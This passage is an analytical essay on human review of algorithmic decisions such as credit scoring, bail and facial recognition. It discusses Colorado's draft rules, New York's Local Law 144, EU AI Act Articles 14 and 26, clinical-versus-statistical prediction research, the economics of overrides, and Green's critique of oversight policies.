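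The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "negligible" in August. Under Standard 1, a factor is negligible only if its impact on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, a factor is negligible if it is not a "substantial" factor, and it may be negligible where other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. Standard 1 is closer to the normal meaning of "de minimis", since few people would call a factor negligible just because another factor mattered much more.

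Both versions presume that a score influenced a decision if it was about the applicant, the decision-maker saw it beforehand, and the outcome agreed with it. All three conditions are met at 563. Under Standard 1, the bank could rebut the presumption with evidence that the officer recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that the officer understood lending, had the power to decide, and reviewed substantial other information that also pointed to refusal. Since the bank's officers see the score first, its refusal would probably remain covered under Standard 1 but might not be under Standard 2.

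The presumption does not fit the refusal at 516 well, because no decision-maker looked at anything. But the applicant does not need the presumption. The score was the only factor and produced the outcome, so the statute's own definition applies.

The department chose Standard 2 in its draft of 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Under the statute, the attorney general has to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect.

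### How broad should the test be?

Business groups think even the October draft covers too much. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software still triggers the presumption, so it will cover more decisions as the software becomes more accurate. The university admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues gives this objection some support, since decisions there tracked the score even though changing the score had no detectable effect.

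This argument is weaker as an objection to the presumption, which only settles who has to produce the evidence. The bank has the officer's notes and the log, while the applicant has only a refusal letter, so most cases would fail if the applicant had to prove influence, whatever the officer had done. Crenshaw also argues that the draft removes the incentive to have people review decisions, but an independent review is what the bank would use to rebut the presumption under Standard 2.

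In a further request that would matter more, the Chamber wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because these tools exercise no discretion of their own. That is reasonable for a rule like "applicants must be 18", but a bank could try to claim the same exclusion for "applicants must score 600". Although people chose that threshold too, the applicant's score is a prediction, and the exclusion would then cover a refusal that nobody reviewed.

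Other objections concern everyday office software. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wants Colorado to accept that sorting cases for human review does not influence the decision. This is plausible when the system only chooses which officer gets a file, but less so when it also marks the file "refuse". The employment law firm Fisher Phillips warns in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that the presumption would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. Colorado probably intended this, but it brings in a lot of ordinary recruitment software. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked the state to tighten its test and pointed to California's much higher threshold. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules instead.

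Critics of narrow tests worry about how easily an organisation can escape them. An employee could spend one minute confirming each of the bank's 250 automatic refusals a month, which would take just over four hours. A regulator who saw the logs might well call this a token review. But regulators see few logs, and meanwhile the bank could tell applicants that a person had made the decision.

An organisation may not even need the employee if it can decide for itself that the law does not apply. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The audit compares the tool's selection rates or scores across sexes and ethnic groups. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, an output does this if the employer relies on it alone,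 gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. Suppose an employer chooses among its finalists by giving a software score 30 percent of the weight and two interviews 35 percent each. The score needs no audit for that decision, but it would if it counted for 34 percent and each interview for 33.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for signs of compliance. They found published audits from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may use no such tools and others may have concluded that their tools carry too little weight to count. Nobody outside the company can tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, which is a serious defect in a law meant to make hiring more transparent. The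 city's enforcement has not made up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

European regulators may soon produce better evidence on hiring. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, has chosen recruitment as the topic of its coordinated action in 2027.

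A test that is too narrow is harder to discover than one that is too broad. Businesses complain publicly about an overly broad test, as they have in Colorado, and the state can add exceptions. People whose cases fall outside a narrow test may never learn that a system scored them. A broad test with a realistic way to rebut it therefore seems the better starting point, provided that the rebuttal requires some record of what the reviewer did.

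### What did the official know?

In British public law, a public official must take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts before deciding. This duty goes back to a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over grammar schools. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats this "duty of inquiry" as one possible ground for challenging public bodies that decide without adequate data. The duty applies whether the official relied on a computer, a consultant or their own judgment, so a court does not first have to settle who made the decision.

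When an official uses an AI system, the duty concerns what the official knew about it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's guide for councils, warns that an authority will be in difficulty if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they are. Suppose a council uses the same score to lend money to residents in hardship, and its officer refuses the applicant with 563 points without knowing that three account inquiries lowered the score. Involving this officer might take the decision outside Article 22A, but it would not satisfy the duty to inquire, which is meant to stop officials from making decisions without such knowledge.

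The Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2020 under a separate duty to consider equality. South Wales Police had used facial recognition software without checking whether it was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept the details of its training data confidential. Officers looked at each match before approaching anyone, but the court held that neither their checks nor the manufacturer's confidentiality excused the force from finding out whether the software was biased.

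The duty to inquire binds only public bodies, so the applicant at the bank cannot use it. Even with public bodies, judges step in only when no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A council that had read the vendor's documentation and asked a few sensible questions would probably meet that standard, even if the score was wrong.

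## The case for a reviewer with power to override

People who want a reviewer with real authority usually begin with the facts a model leaves out. A credit score depends only on the inputs the modeller chose, while a loan officer can learn other facts by reading a letter or making a phone call. Supporters add that a refused applicant deserves a person's attention, and that somebody at the bank should have to answer for the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) described the right in its title as an emerging legal claim, which European law had embraced in the GDPR and American law was moving toward, although no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

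### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. In his example, a sociologist uses an equation based on a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to predict a 90 percent probability that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation's prediction.

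This doesn't mean that the equation was badly made. Suppose that one professor in 1,000 has a broken leg on any given evening, and that none of them go out. The average over all professors is then

P(go) = 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 0.9009 ≈ 0.90

Leaving out broken legs barely reduces the equation's average accuracy, and the modeller's sample might not contain any. But the prediction is badly wrong for this professor, and anyone who sees the plaster cast can tell. The case for a reviewer depends on there being many kinds of facts like this. Each kind may be too rare to include in a model, but a reviewer with a large caseload could come across one or another of them fairly often.

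Meehl, who generally favoured formulas, explained in 1957 why this example is so clear. Anyone can verify a fracture, it almost always keeps people at home, and the link between the two doesn't depend on a doubtful theory. Few facts in a loan file are as clear. The closest is the false entry behind the score of 516. The applicant at 563, who made three inquiries while looking for a cheaper account, has a weaker case, because even if that explanation is true, people who look for cheaper accounts might still default more often than others.

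*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes correcting factual errors from adjusting a sound output to unusual circumstances. For example, a program may calculate a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should adjust the estimate. Reviewers might also correct bias, where an output fits the data but reflects an injustice in them.

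Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without a reviewer. Its MIDAS software flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they did not reply, it began taking their tax refunds and wages. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found that 93 percent of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those involving a person. But the agency did not assign cases to reviewers at random, so the reviewed cases may have been stronger from the start. The error rate was also still high when a person was involved.

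### Individual justice, dignity and accountability

Some supporters would want a reviewer even if "broken legs", cases where a person knows a decisive fact that the system lacks, were very rare. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to inferring that, if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes the ideal behind this objection as assessing people case by case, as unique individuals. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal.

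One difficulty is that people generalise too. An officer who distrusts an applicant with three recent inquiries is probably generalising from earlier applicants, a smaller sample than the model had. Binns also warns that an institution may distribute human judgment unevenly. The bank does this when it sends the applicant who scored 563 to an officer but automatically refuses the one who scored 516.

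According to the argument from dignity, letting a machine decide something as serious as a home or a prison sentence treats a person as an object, reducing them to what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave called a "data shadow". In its strongest form, the argument requires a person to decide even where the machine decides better, a view that another legal scholar, Tal Zarsky, has called "neo-Luddite". Crootof and colleagues suggest that a weaker version may be easier to accept, in which a reviewer protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the applicant's circumstances or making it possible to challenge the decision. This version is more convincing, but it makes dignity depend on how the review works. An officer who confirms a refusal in two minutes, without hearing from the applicant, does little more for the applicant's dignity than an automated refusal would.

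Some evidence suggests that people care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether the data was gathered for that decision or aggregated by a third party. A credit bureau is such a third party, so adding a loan officer to a decision based on its score may do little to make a refusal look legitimate.

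The simplest of these arguments is that a person, unlike a model, can be held accountable for a decision. A regulator can ask an officer why the bank refused an applicant, and the bank can discipline an officer who was careless. But this is fair only if the officer could have decided otherwise. It is unfair to blame an officer for a refusal if the bank gave them two minutes to review the application and no authority to approve it.

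### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns much of this view into law for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Its rule on human oversight, given as amended in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer, here the bank, to take. Both must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

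Article 14(4)(a) requires that the reviewer be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A loan officer should therefore know that the score does not reflect why someone made three inquiries.

Clause (b) requires that the reviewer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest clause, because an officer who knows about the bias may still have forty files to clear by the evening and too little time to check each one properly. A draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by Germany's standards body DIN, would go further. Its contents list has one section on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it.

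Clause (c) requires the reviewer to be able to interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available. An officer should understand that a score of 563 estimates risk from how other borrowers behaved. But interpreting the score correctly won't reveal a false entry in the data, since the score means the same thing whether or not the data are true.

Under clause (d), a reviewer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. At the bank, an officer might assess a file without looking at the score, approve an applicant despite the score, or reopen a refusal already sent. The software has to support each of these separately, and the draft standard has a section for each. If a bank's officers can approve the applicant at 563 but cannot reopen the automatic refusal at 516, the bank has probably provided only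 part of what clause (d) describes.

Finally, clause (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For a lending system, this presumably means that applications wait for an officer, since refusing everyone in the queue when the software stops would be poor design.

All five clauses apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they concern what a reviewer is able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and does not require anyone to look at every output. The draft standard includes retrospective review as a category of oversight, alongside continuous monitoring and alerts that call in a person. A bank might therefore argue that checking a sample of old refusals is enough.

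The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person misses one false match in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. The real benefit will be smaller, because both are looking at the same two similar faces and will often make the same mistake.

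Police, border and asylum authorities do not need the two-person check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because these authorities are likely to be among the main users of the technology. But under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects solely because software matched a face in recorded footage.

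### The bank's duties and when they start

A reviewer's powers do little if the bank gives the job to someone who cannot use them. Article 26(2) therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The untrained "amateur" whom the OECD described as the typical user of a credit score would not qualify. But Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the Act sets no limit on how many files an officer may have to review in a day.

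Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Adding a reviewer does not exempt a bank from these duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, although it does matter under Article 22 of the GDPR.

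None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the start date for listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. DIN notes that the draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October.

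If a system is already in use when the rules take effect, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A private bank could introduce a scoring model in November 2027, leave its design largely unchanged, and never have to apply Article 14 to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The same regulation weakened the Act's general duty on training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it. The stricter duty toward reviewers remains, and Article 26(2) keeps its original wording in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

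### Forms of override

Clause (d) doesn't specify how a reviewer overrides an output, and the method affects how often reviewers will do it. The examples in the table are real except for the loan examples, which are invented.

| Form | Effect on the reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Has to respond to every case, but confirming is the quickest way to clear the queue | Fraud findings in Michigan after a 2017 settlement |
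| Veto within a time limit | Agrees by doing nothing, so a backlog favours the system | A loan refusal that goes out at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops it |
| Free choice | Can disagree at no extra cost, and can also follow a hunch | Wisconsin judges using COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing |
| Written reasons | Has more work when disagreeing | An officer who must explain any approval below 600 |
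| Supervisor's consent | Has to persuade someone, and may look difficult for asking often | An officer who needs a manager's signature for the same approval |
| One direction only | Can correct only one kind of mistake | VioGén, with which Spanish police assess domestic violence risk and can raise the level but not lower it |
| Stopping the whole system | Affects every case at once and must justify the disruption | Suspension of a risky system under Article 26 |

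Small costs can have large effects. Suppose an officer would give up ten minutes to correct a wrong output, and ten minutes to avoid overriding a right one. Let *q* be the probability, in the officer's view, that the output is wrong, and *c* the number of extra minutes that an override takes. Overriding is then worthwhile for the officer if

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > *c*, or *q* > (10 + *c*) / 20

If overriding takes no more work than agreeing, *c* is zero and the officer overrides whenever the output seems more likely wrong than right. If the officer has to spend four minutes writing down reasons, *q* must exceed 70 percent before the officer overrides. If getting a supervisor's consent takes eight minutes, *q* must exceed 90 percent, and if it takes ten, the officer never overrides. The bank could remove this bias toward agreeing by requiring reasons for agreement as well, although officers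 would probably soon start pasting in a standard sentence.

A true broken leg would pass even the 90 percent test, because an officer who has seen the cast is nearly certain. The greater danger is that the officer never reads the file. If one file in 50 contains such a fact, and finding it is worth 10 minutes to the officer, then reading a file is worth an average of 12 seconds, even when overriding takes no effort. An officer who thinks only of their own time won't take five minutes to read a file for that, so the bank has to set aside the time and require the reading, whichever form of override it chooses.

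Officers also have reason to worry about blame. If an officer approves a loan against the recommendation and the borrower defaults, the file shows who approved it, but nobody finds out when a refused applicant would have repaid. So agreeing with a refusal is safer for officers, even when they doubt it.

Allowing overrides in only one direction makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other. Failing to protect a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who turns out to be safe, but VioGén's rule also means that police cannot correct a risk level that is too high. If a bank's officers could only change refusals to approvals, they could not reject an applicant who scored 700 points but submitted a forged payslip.

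Stopping the system suits errors that affect many people at once. If a software update deletes every applicant's income from their files, officers should not have to discover this one file at a time. Crootof and colleagues compare this kind of role to that of a pilot who is supposed to take over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive. But a junior officer is unlikely to halt a bank's lending on a suspicion, so the bank should decide in advance what triggers a stop.

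### What the view predicts

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for having a person in the loop, and some, such as preserving jobs or slowing a process down, have nothing to do with accuracy. The main argument for overrides is about accuracy, and it can be tested. If it is right, reviewers will find errors that the system cannot detect, and their changes will improve decisions. Reviewers should do better when they have information that the model lacks than when they only look again at the same data.

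The first prediction can be true even if the second is false. Suppose that 15 of the bank's 150 recommendations on referred files are wrong, and that officers change nine recommendations. If they correct six wrong ones and reverse three correct ones, the number of wrong decisions falls from 15 to 12. If they correct three and reverse six, it rises to 18. In the second case, the officers changed 20 percent of the wrong recommendations and only 4 percent of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they still made the bank's decisions worse. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of them are corrections.

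## The case for few overrides

Supporters of few overrides accept that a reviewer sometimes finds a decisive fact. In other cases, they expect a reviewer who can depart from a well-tested formula to replace more right answers than wrong ones. In *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Relihan quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman telling a 2018 conference that people and machines can work together "provided that machines have the last word".

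### Clinical and statistical prediction

The case for few overrides comes from an old argument in psychology about clinical and statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts informally, while in statistical (or actuarial) prediction, a formula combines them based on what happened in past cases.

In Illinois in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men who came before the parole board, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable fact. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the results with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When Burgess's method predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86 percent of the time, against 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51 percent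 of the time, against 30 and 51 percent. The method was therefore at least as accurate as either psychiatrist, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could say "uncertain".

Meehl's 1954 book drew on about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas, and the formula equalled or beat the experts in all of them. He limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, where the expert and the formula have the same facts. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

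Later reviews mostly support him, though the gap is often small. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The experts' experience didn't change the pattern, and they did relatively worse when the data included interviews, which weakens the case for having a loan officer meet the applicant.

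The evidence from medicine is less favourable to formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic formulas and concluded that the formulas were "rarely superior". In 36 of them, both missed a similar proportion of diagnoses. The formula missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in those two it also raised more false alarms. Many of the studies had weaknesses that probably favoured the formulas. But in 33 of the comparisons the doctors collected data in a structured way, often recording the same facts the formula used, which may have made their judgment better than usual.

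Whether doctors or a formula do better also depends on which mistakes matter more. In one study of more than 8,000 emergency patients, doctors judged 67 percent unlikely to have a blood clot in the lung, and 3.0 percent of those patients had one. A formula cleared only 24 percent, of whom 1.3 percent had a clot. The formula was safer but would have sent far more people for tests.

Recht thinks formulas win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. If 80 of 100 applicants with identical files will repay, the best prediction for each of them is "repays". An officer with no further information who picks out 20 as likely defaulters lowers the expected accuracy. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the officer knows only what is in the file, which people who favour overrides would deny.

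### Judges and bail

American judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the defendants would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided instead of the judges. With the same number of people in jail, crime (which here includes failing to appear in court) would have fallen by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, up to 41.9 percent fewer people could have been jailed with no increase in crime.

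Researchers see outcomes only for the defendants who were released, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. This is called the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of it by using the fact that cases are assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. They could start with the people lenient judges had released, have the algorithm jail the riskiest until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and then compare the remaining crime with that under the stricter judge.

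This is strong evidence that judges misjudge risk, but weaker evidence about overrides. The simulation compared judges alone with an algorithm alone, as most of the psychologists' studies had done. A judge whose predictions are worse than the algorithm's over a whole year might still be right in the few cases where the two disagree most sharply. The Jerusalem Post reported a later analysis in which the average judge made systematic prediction mistakes about roughly 30 percent of defendants. It notes that the effect of replacing people with algorithms depends on a trade-off between judges' misuse of information the algorithm also has and any useful information that only the judges have.

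### Why reviewers might spoil good predictions

*Imperfect Oracle* (Sunstein, 2025) compares bias to a scale that always shows people as heavier than they are. Noise is scatter with no consistent direction. A formula gives the same answer to identical files, but an officer might approve the applicant with 563 points on Tuesday and refuse someone with the same file on Thursday, because the morning went badly or the previous applicant was worse.

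The bail researchers tested for noise in the judges' decisions by training a second model to predict them. This model had no information that the judges lacked, yet it made better choices than they did. It kept the judges' usual way of weighing the facts but removed the variation from one case to the next. The judges apparently lost more through inconsistency than they may have gained from seeing the defendant in court.

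Vivid facts can also mislead people who override a tool. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* covers 1,259 young offenders whose probation officers could change the risk level from a scoring tool. The officers did so for 10.8 percent of them, and more often for younger offenders who had committed a sexual or violent offence. The tool estimates how likely reoffending is, whereas an officer may sensibly worry more about a violent offender because a repeat offence would do more harm. Such overrides are meant for exceptional cases, according to Parent and colleagues (2022) in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, and 10.8 percent is a high rate for exceptions. The paper also reports that earlier studies found that overrides made the tool's predictions worse.

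Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 article in *Science* that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula saw too many exceptions, or "broken legs", and changed more correct conclusions to wrong ones than the reverse. They thought clinicians might do better if they overrode the formula less often, but said nobody had studied this properly. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and suggest that experts should sometimes hand their cases to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to use.

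### When an override helps

Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes, so that changing a wrong output always makes it right and changing a right one always makes it wrong. Reviewers override a share *q* of all cases, and the system was wrong in a share *p* of the cases they override. They gain *qp* in accuracy from corrections and lose *q*(1 − *p*) from new mistakes:

change in accuracy = *qp* − *q*(1 − *p*) = *q*(2*p* − 1)

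The result is positive only if *p* is more than one half. If a system is right 90 percent of the time and reviewers override 10 percent of its outputs at random, *p* is 0.1 and accuracy changes by 0.1 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.08, from 90 percent to 82 percent. In 1,000 cases, the reviewers would correct 10 decisions and change 90 correct ones to incorrect.

Real reviewers don't choose at random, so it helps to ask how well they must tell right outputs from wrong ones. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers override a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones, corrections outnumber new mistakes when

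*he* > *f*(1 − *e*), or *h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

| System's accuracy | Accuracy after random overrides in 10% of cases | How many times likelier reviewers must be to override a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 82% | 9 |
| 95% | 86% | 19 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 99 |

Officers who override 20 percent of wrong outputs and 4 percent of right ones, a ratio of five, would improve a system that is right 60 percent of the time and worsen one that is right 90 percent of the time. So a bank that buys a better model should expect overrides to start doing harm if its officers keep overriding at the same rates. It should also expect overrides to work best where the model is least sure, which is a reason to send officers the cases with middle scores.

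### When one mistake costs more

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, and few institutions do. Let *S* be what a correct override saves and *C* what a mistaken one costs. An override is then worthwhile on average if

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *S*)

Suppose a bad loan costs the bank €4,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it €1,000 in lost profit. An officer who wants to approve someone the system would refuse needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the person will repay. An officer who wants to refuse someone the system would approve needs to be only more than 20 percent sure that the person will default. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant €3,000, and the bank counts that loss, the threshold for approval falls from 80 percent to 50 percent. Much of the argument about how often to override is about whose losses to include in *S* and *C*.

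On the bank's figures, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 20 percent. A small piece of good news could justify approving an applicant at 22 percent, but the bank has little at stake. Approval gains it about €100 on average if the true risk is 18 percent and loses about the same if it is 22 percent. A false entry, like the one behind the score of 516, matters more. If it made a borrower with a 5 percent risk look like one with a 60 percent risk, approval would be worth €750 to the bank. Officers who spend their time on borderline files may miss the overrides that are worth most.

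### Three objections

A formula may predict the wrong thing. The share *p* doesn't capture this problem, because it counts an output as wrong only if the predicted outcome turns out differently. A bail judge who cares mostly about violence, or about racial inequity, can look incompetent when measured against a broader prediction of crime. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this objection with simulations in which every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. Their answer works better for bail than for lending, because a model that predicts default doesn't measure whether repaying a loan would ruin the borrower. Supporters of few overrides can reply that the bank should change the model or its lending rules, so that every applicant benefits and not only those who get a sympathetic officer. This reply seems right where the missing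 aim can be written down.

Another objection is that accuracy isn't the only legitimate aim. Recht points out that people care more about what a decision does to them than about its average effect, and that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no formula includes. This is a good reason not to turn every decision into a prediction. It is a less persuasive defence of overrides when the decision does depend on a prediction, because a mistaken override also harms an individual, such as a borrower whom an officer refuses on a hunch despite a sound recommendation to approve.

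The most damaging objection is that some reviewers can meet the condition, even if the mathematics is right. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that 90 percent of bail judges do worse than the algorithm when they can overrule it, which leaves one in ten who don't. Some subjects also suit formulas badly. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, want people to stay in control of political forecasts, because the data are hard to quantify and comparable past cases are hard to find. Formulas also become outdated, so a reviewer who was right to defer to a new model may be wrong to defer to it later. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they stop working within years.

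### Narrow exceptions, checked afterwards

Few supporters would forbid overrides altogether. A forged payslip or a debt that belongs to somebody else is a good reason for one, because a loan officer can verify it without forming a new opinion about facts the model has already used. Kahneman's example is a bank employee who notices that a borrower the computer approved was once arrested for fraud. This is a slightly weaker reason, because an arrest is not a conviction and a bank that trusted arrest records could add them to the model.

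Meehl proposed keeping score of how often a clinician is right when saying that a case is different, and ignoring the claim if the formula has done better. He ends his book by saying that, on these terms, "the actuary will have the final word".

A bank could apply this by listing the permitted grounds for an override in advance and having officers record the model's output, the ground and the evidence before they change anything. It would later calculate *p* for each ground, and for each officer with enough cases, and remove the grounds that fail the test. If a ground succeeds often, the bank could add the fact behind it to the model, and officers would no longer need that override.

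The audit has two practical problems. The first, known as selective labels, is that the bank can check overrides that approved a loan but not those that refused one, unless it grants some of the refused loans anyway. The second is that there are few overrides to check. Nine a month make 108 a year, and even if the bank could observe the result of every one, its estimate of *p* would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. If the overrides were split evenly among five officers, the margin for each officer would be about 21 points, too wide to tell a fairly good officer from one who is guessing.

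## The case that human review shields bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments adopt systems they ought to reject because they can promise that a person will check the output, and that people mostly can't do this checking. People who debate how often staff should override a system usually assume that the institution will use one, an assumption Green questions.

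### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms and found three approaches in them. Of the documents, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Most high-stakes systems already have a person deciding, and an agency can add one in name only |
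| Stress the reviewer's discretion | 14 | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors screening reports of child neglect need not follow the score | People tend to override the wrong outputs |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do little good |

Green relies on earlier experiments and field studies for the claim that people override badly. Police in London thought that matches from live facial recognition were correct three times as often as they were. American judges departed from risk scores more readily, but often to jail people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The findings on judges are good evidence that discretion can add bias, but weaker evidence that the judges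 predicted badly, since a judge who jails more people may just be less willing to take risks.

Under the documents that call for "meaningful" involvement, reviewers should understand the system, consider all the relevant information, and have the authority to disagree. Reviewers often have that authority already. As for understanding, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

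Green also thinks the reviewer's job is close to impossible. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This argument is less convincing when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. Green mentions one study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many erroneous scores, but gives it little weight.

This evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, and some of it came from experiments on members of the public. Newer experiments on reviewers are also relevant.

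### How a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green also argues that a promise of human review lends legitimacy to systems that nobody should use. Suppose a welfare office's staff get 120 of every 1,000 claims wrong. The office would normally refuse to buy software that gets 200 wrong, but the vendor points out that staff will review every output, so the office buys it. If staff correct 60 mistakes and introduce 20 new ones, 160 wrong decisions remain. Review has reduced the software's errors, but claimants are still worse off than when staff decided the claims themselves and got 120 wrong.

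According to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a person is involved in the decision.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court required a list of warnings to accompany the scores. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because scores can't improve sentencing unless they are allowed to change some sentences. This reading is a little harsh, since a score could matter in other cases without having mattered in Loomis's. But the court did respond to doubts about the tool's accuracy by telling judges to be careful with it, when it could have kept the tool out of court until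 those doubts were resolved.

If an agency expects its staff to override a system often because the system is inaccurate, or if the system leaves out something essential to the decision, Green wants the agency to improve the system or stop using it. People who favor few overrides would agree with much of this, but they would trust the improved model sooner.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer also gives the institution somebody to blame. In the first known American case of its kind, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The companies behind the software also blamed the police. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Such software is safe only if officers treat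 each match as a lead to check, and Green doubts they can do this reliably.

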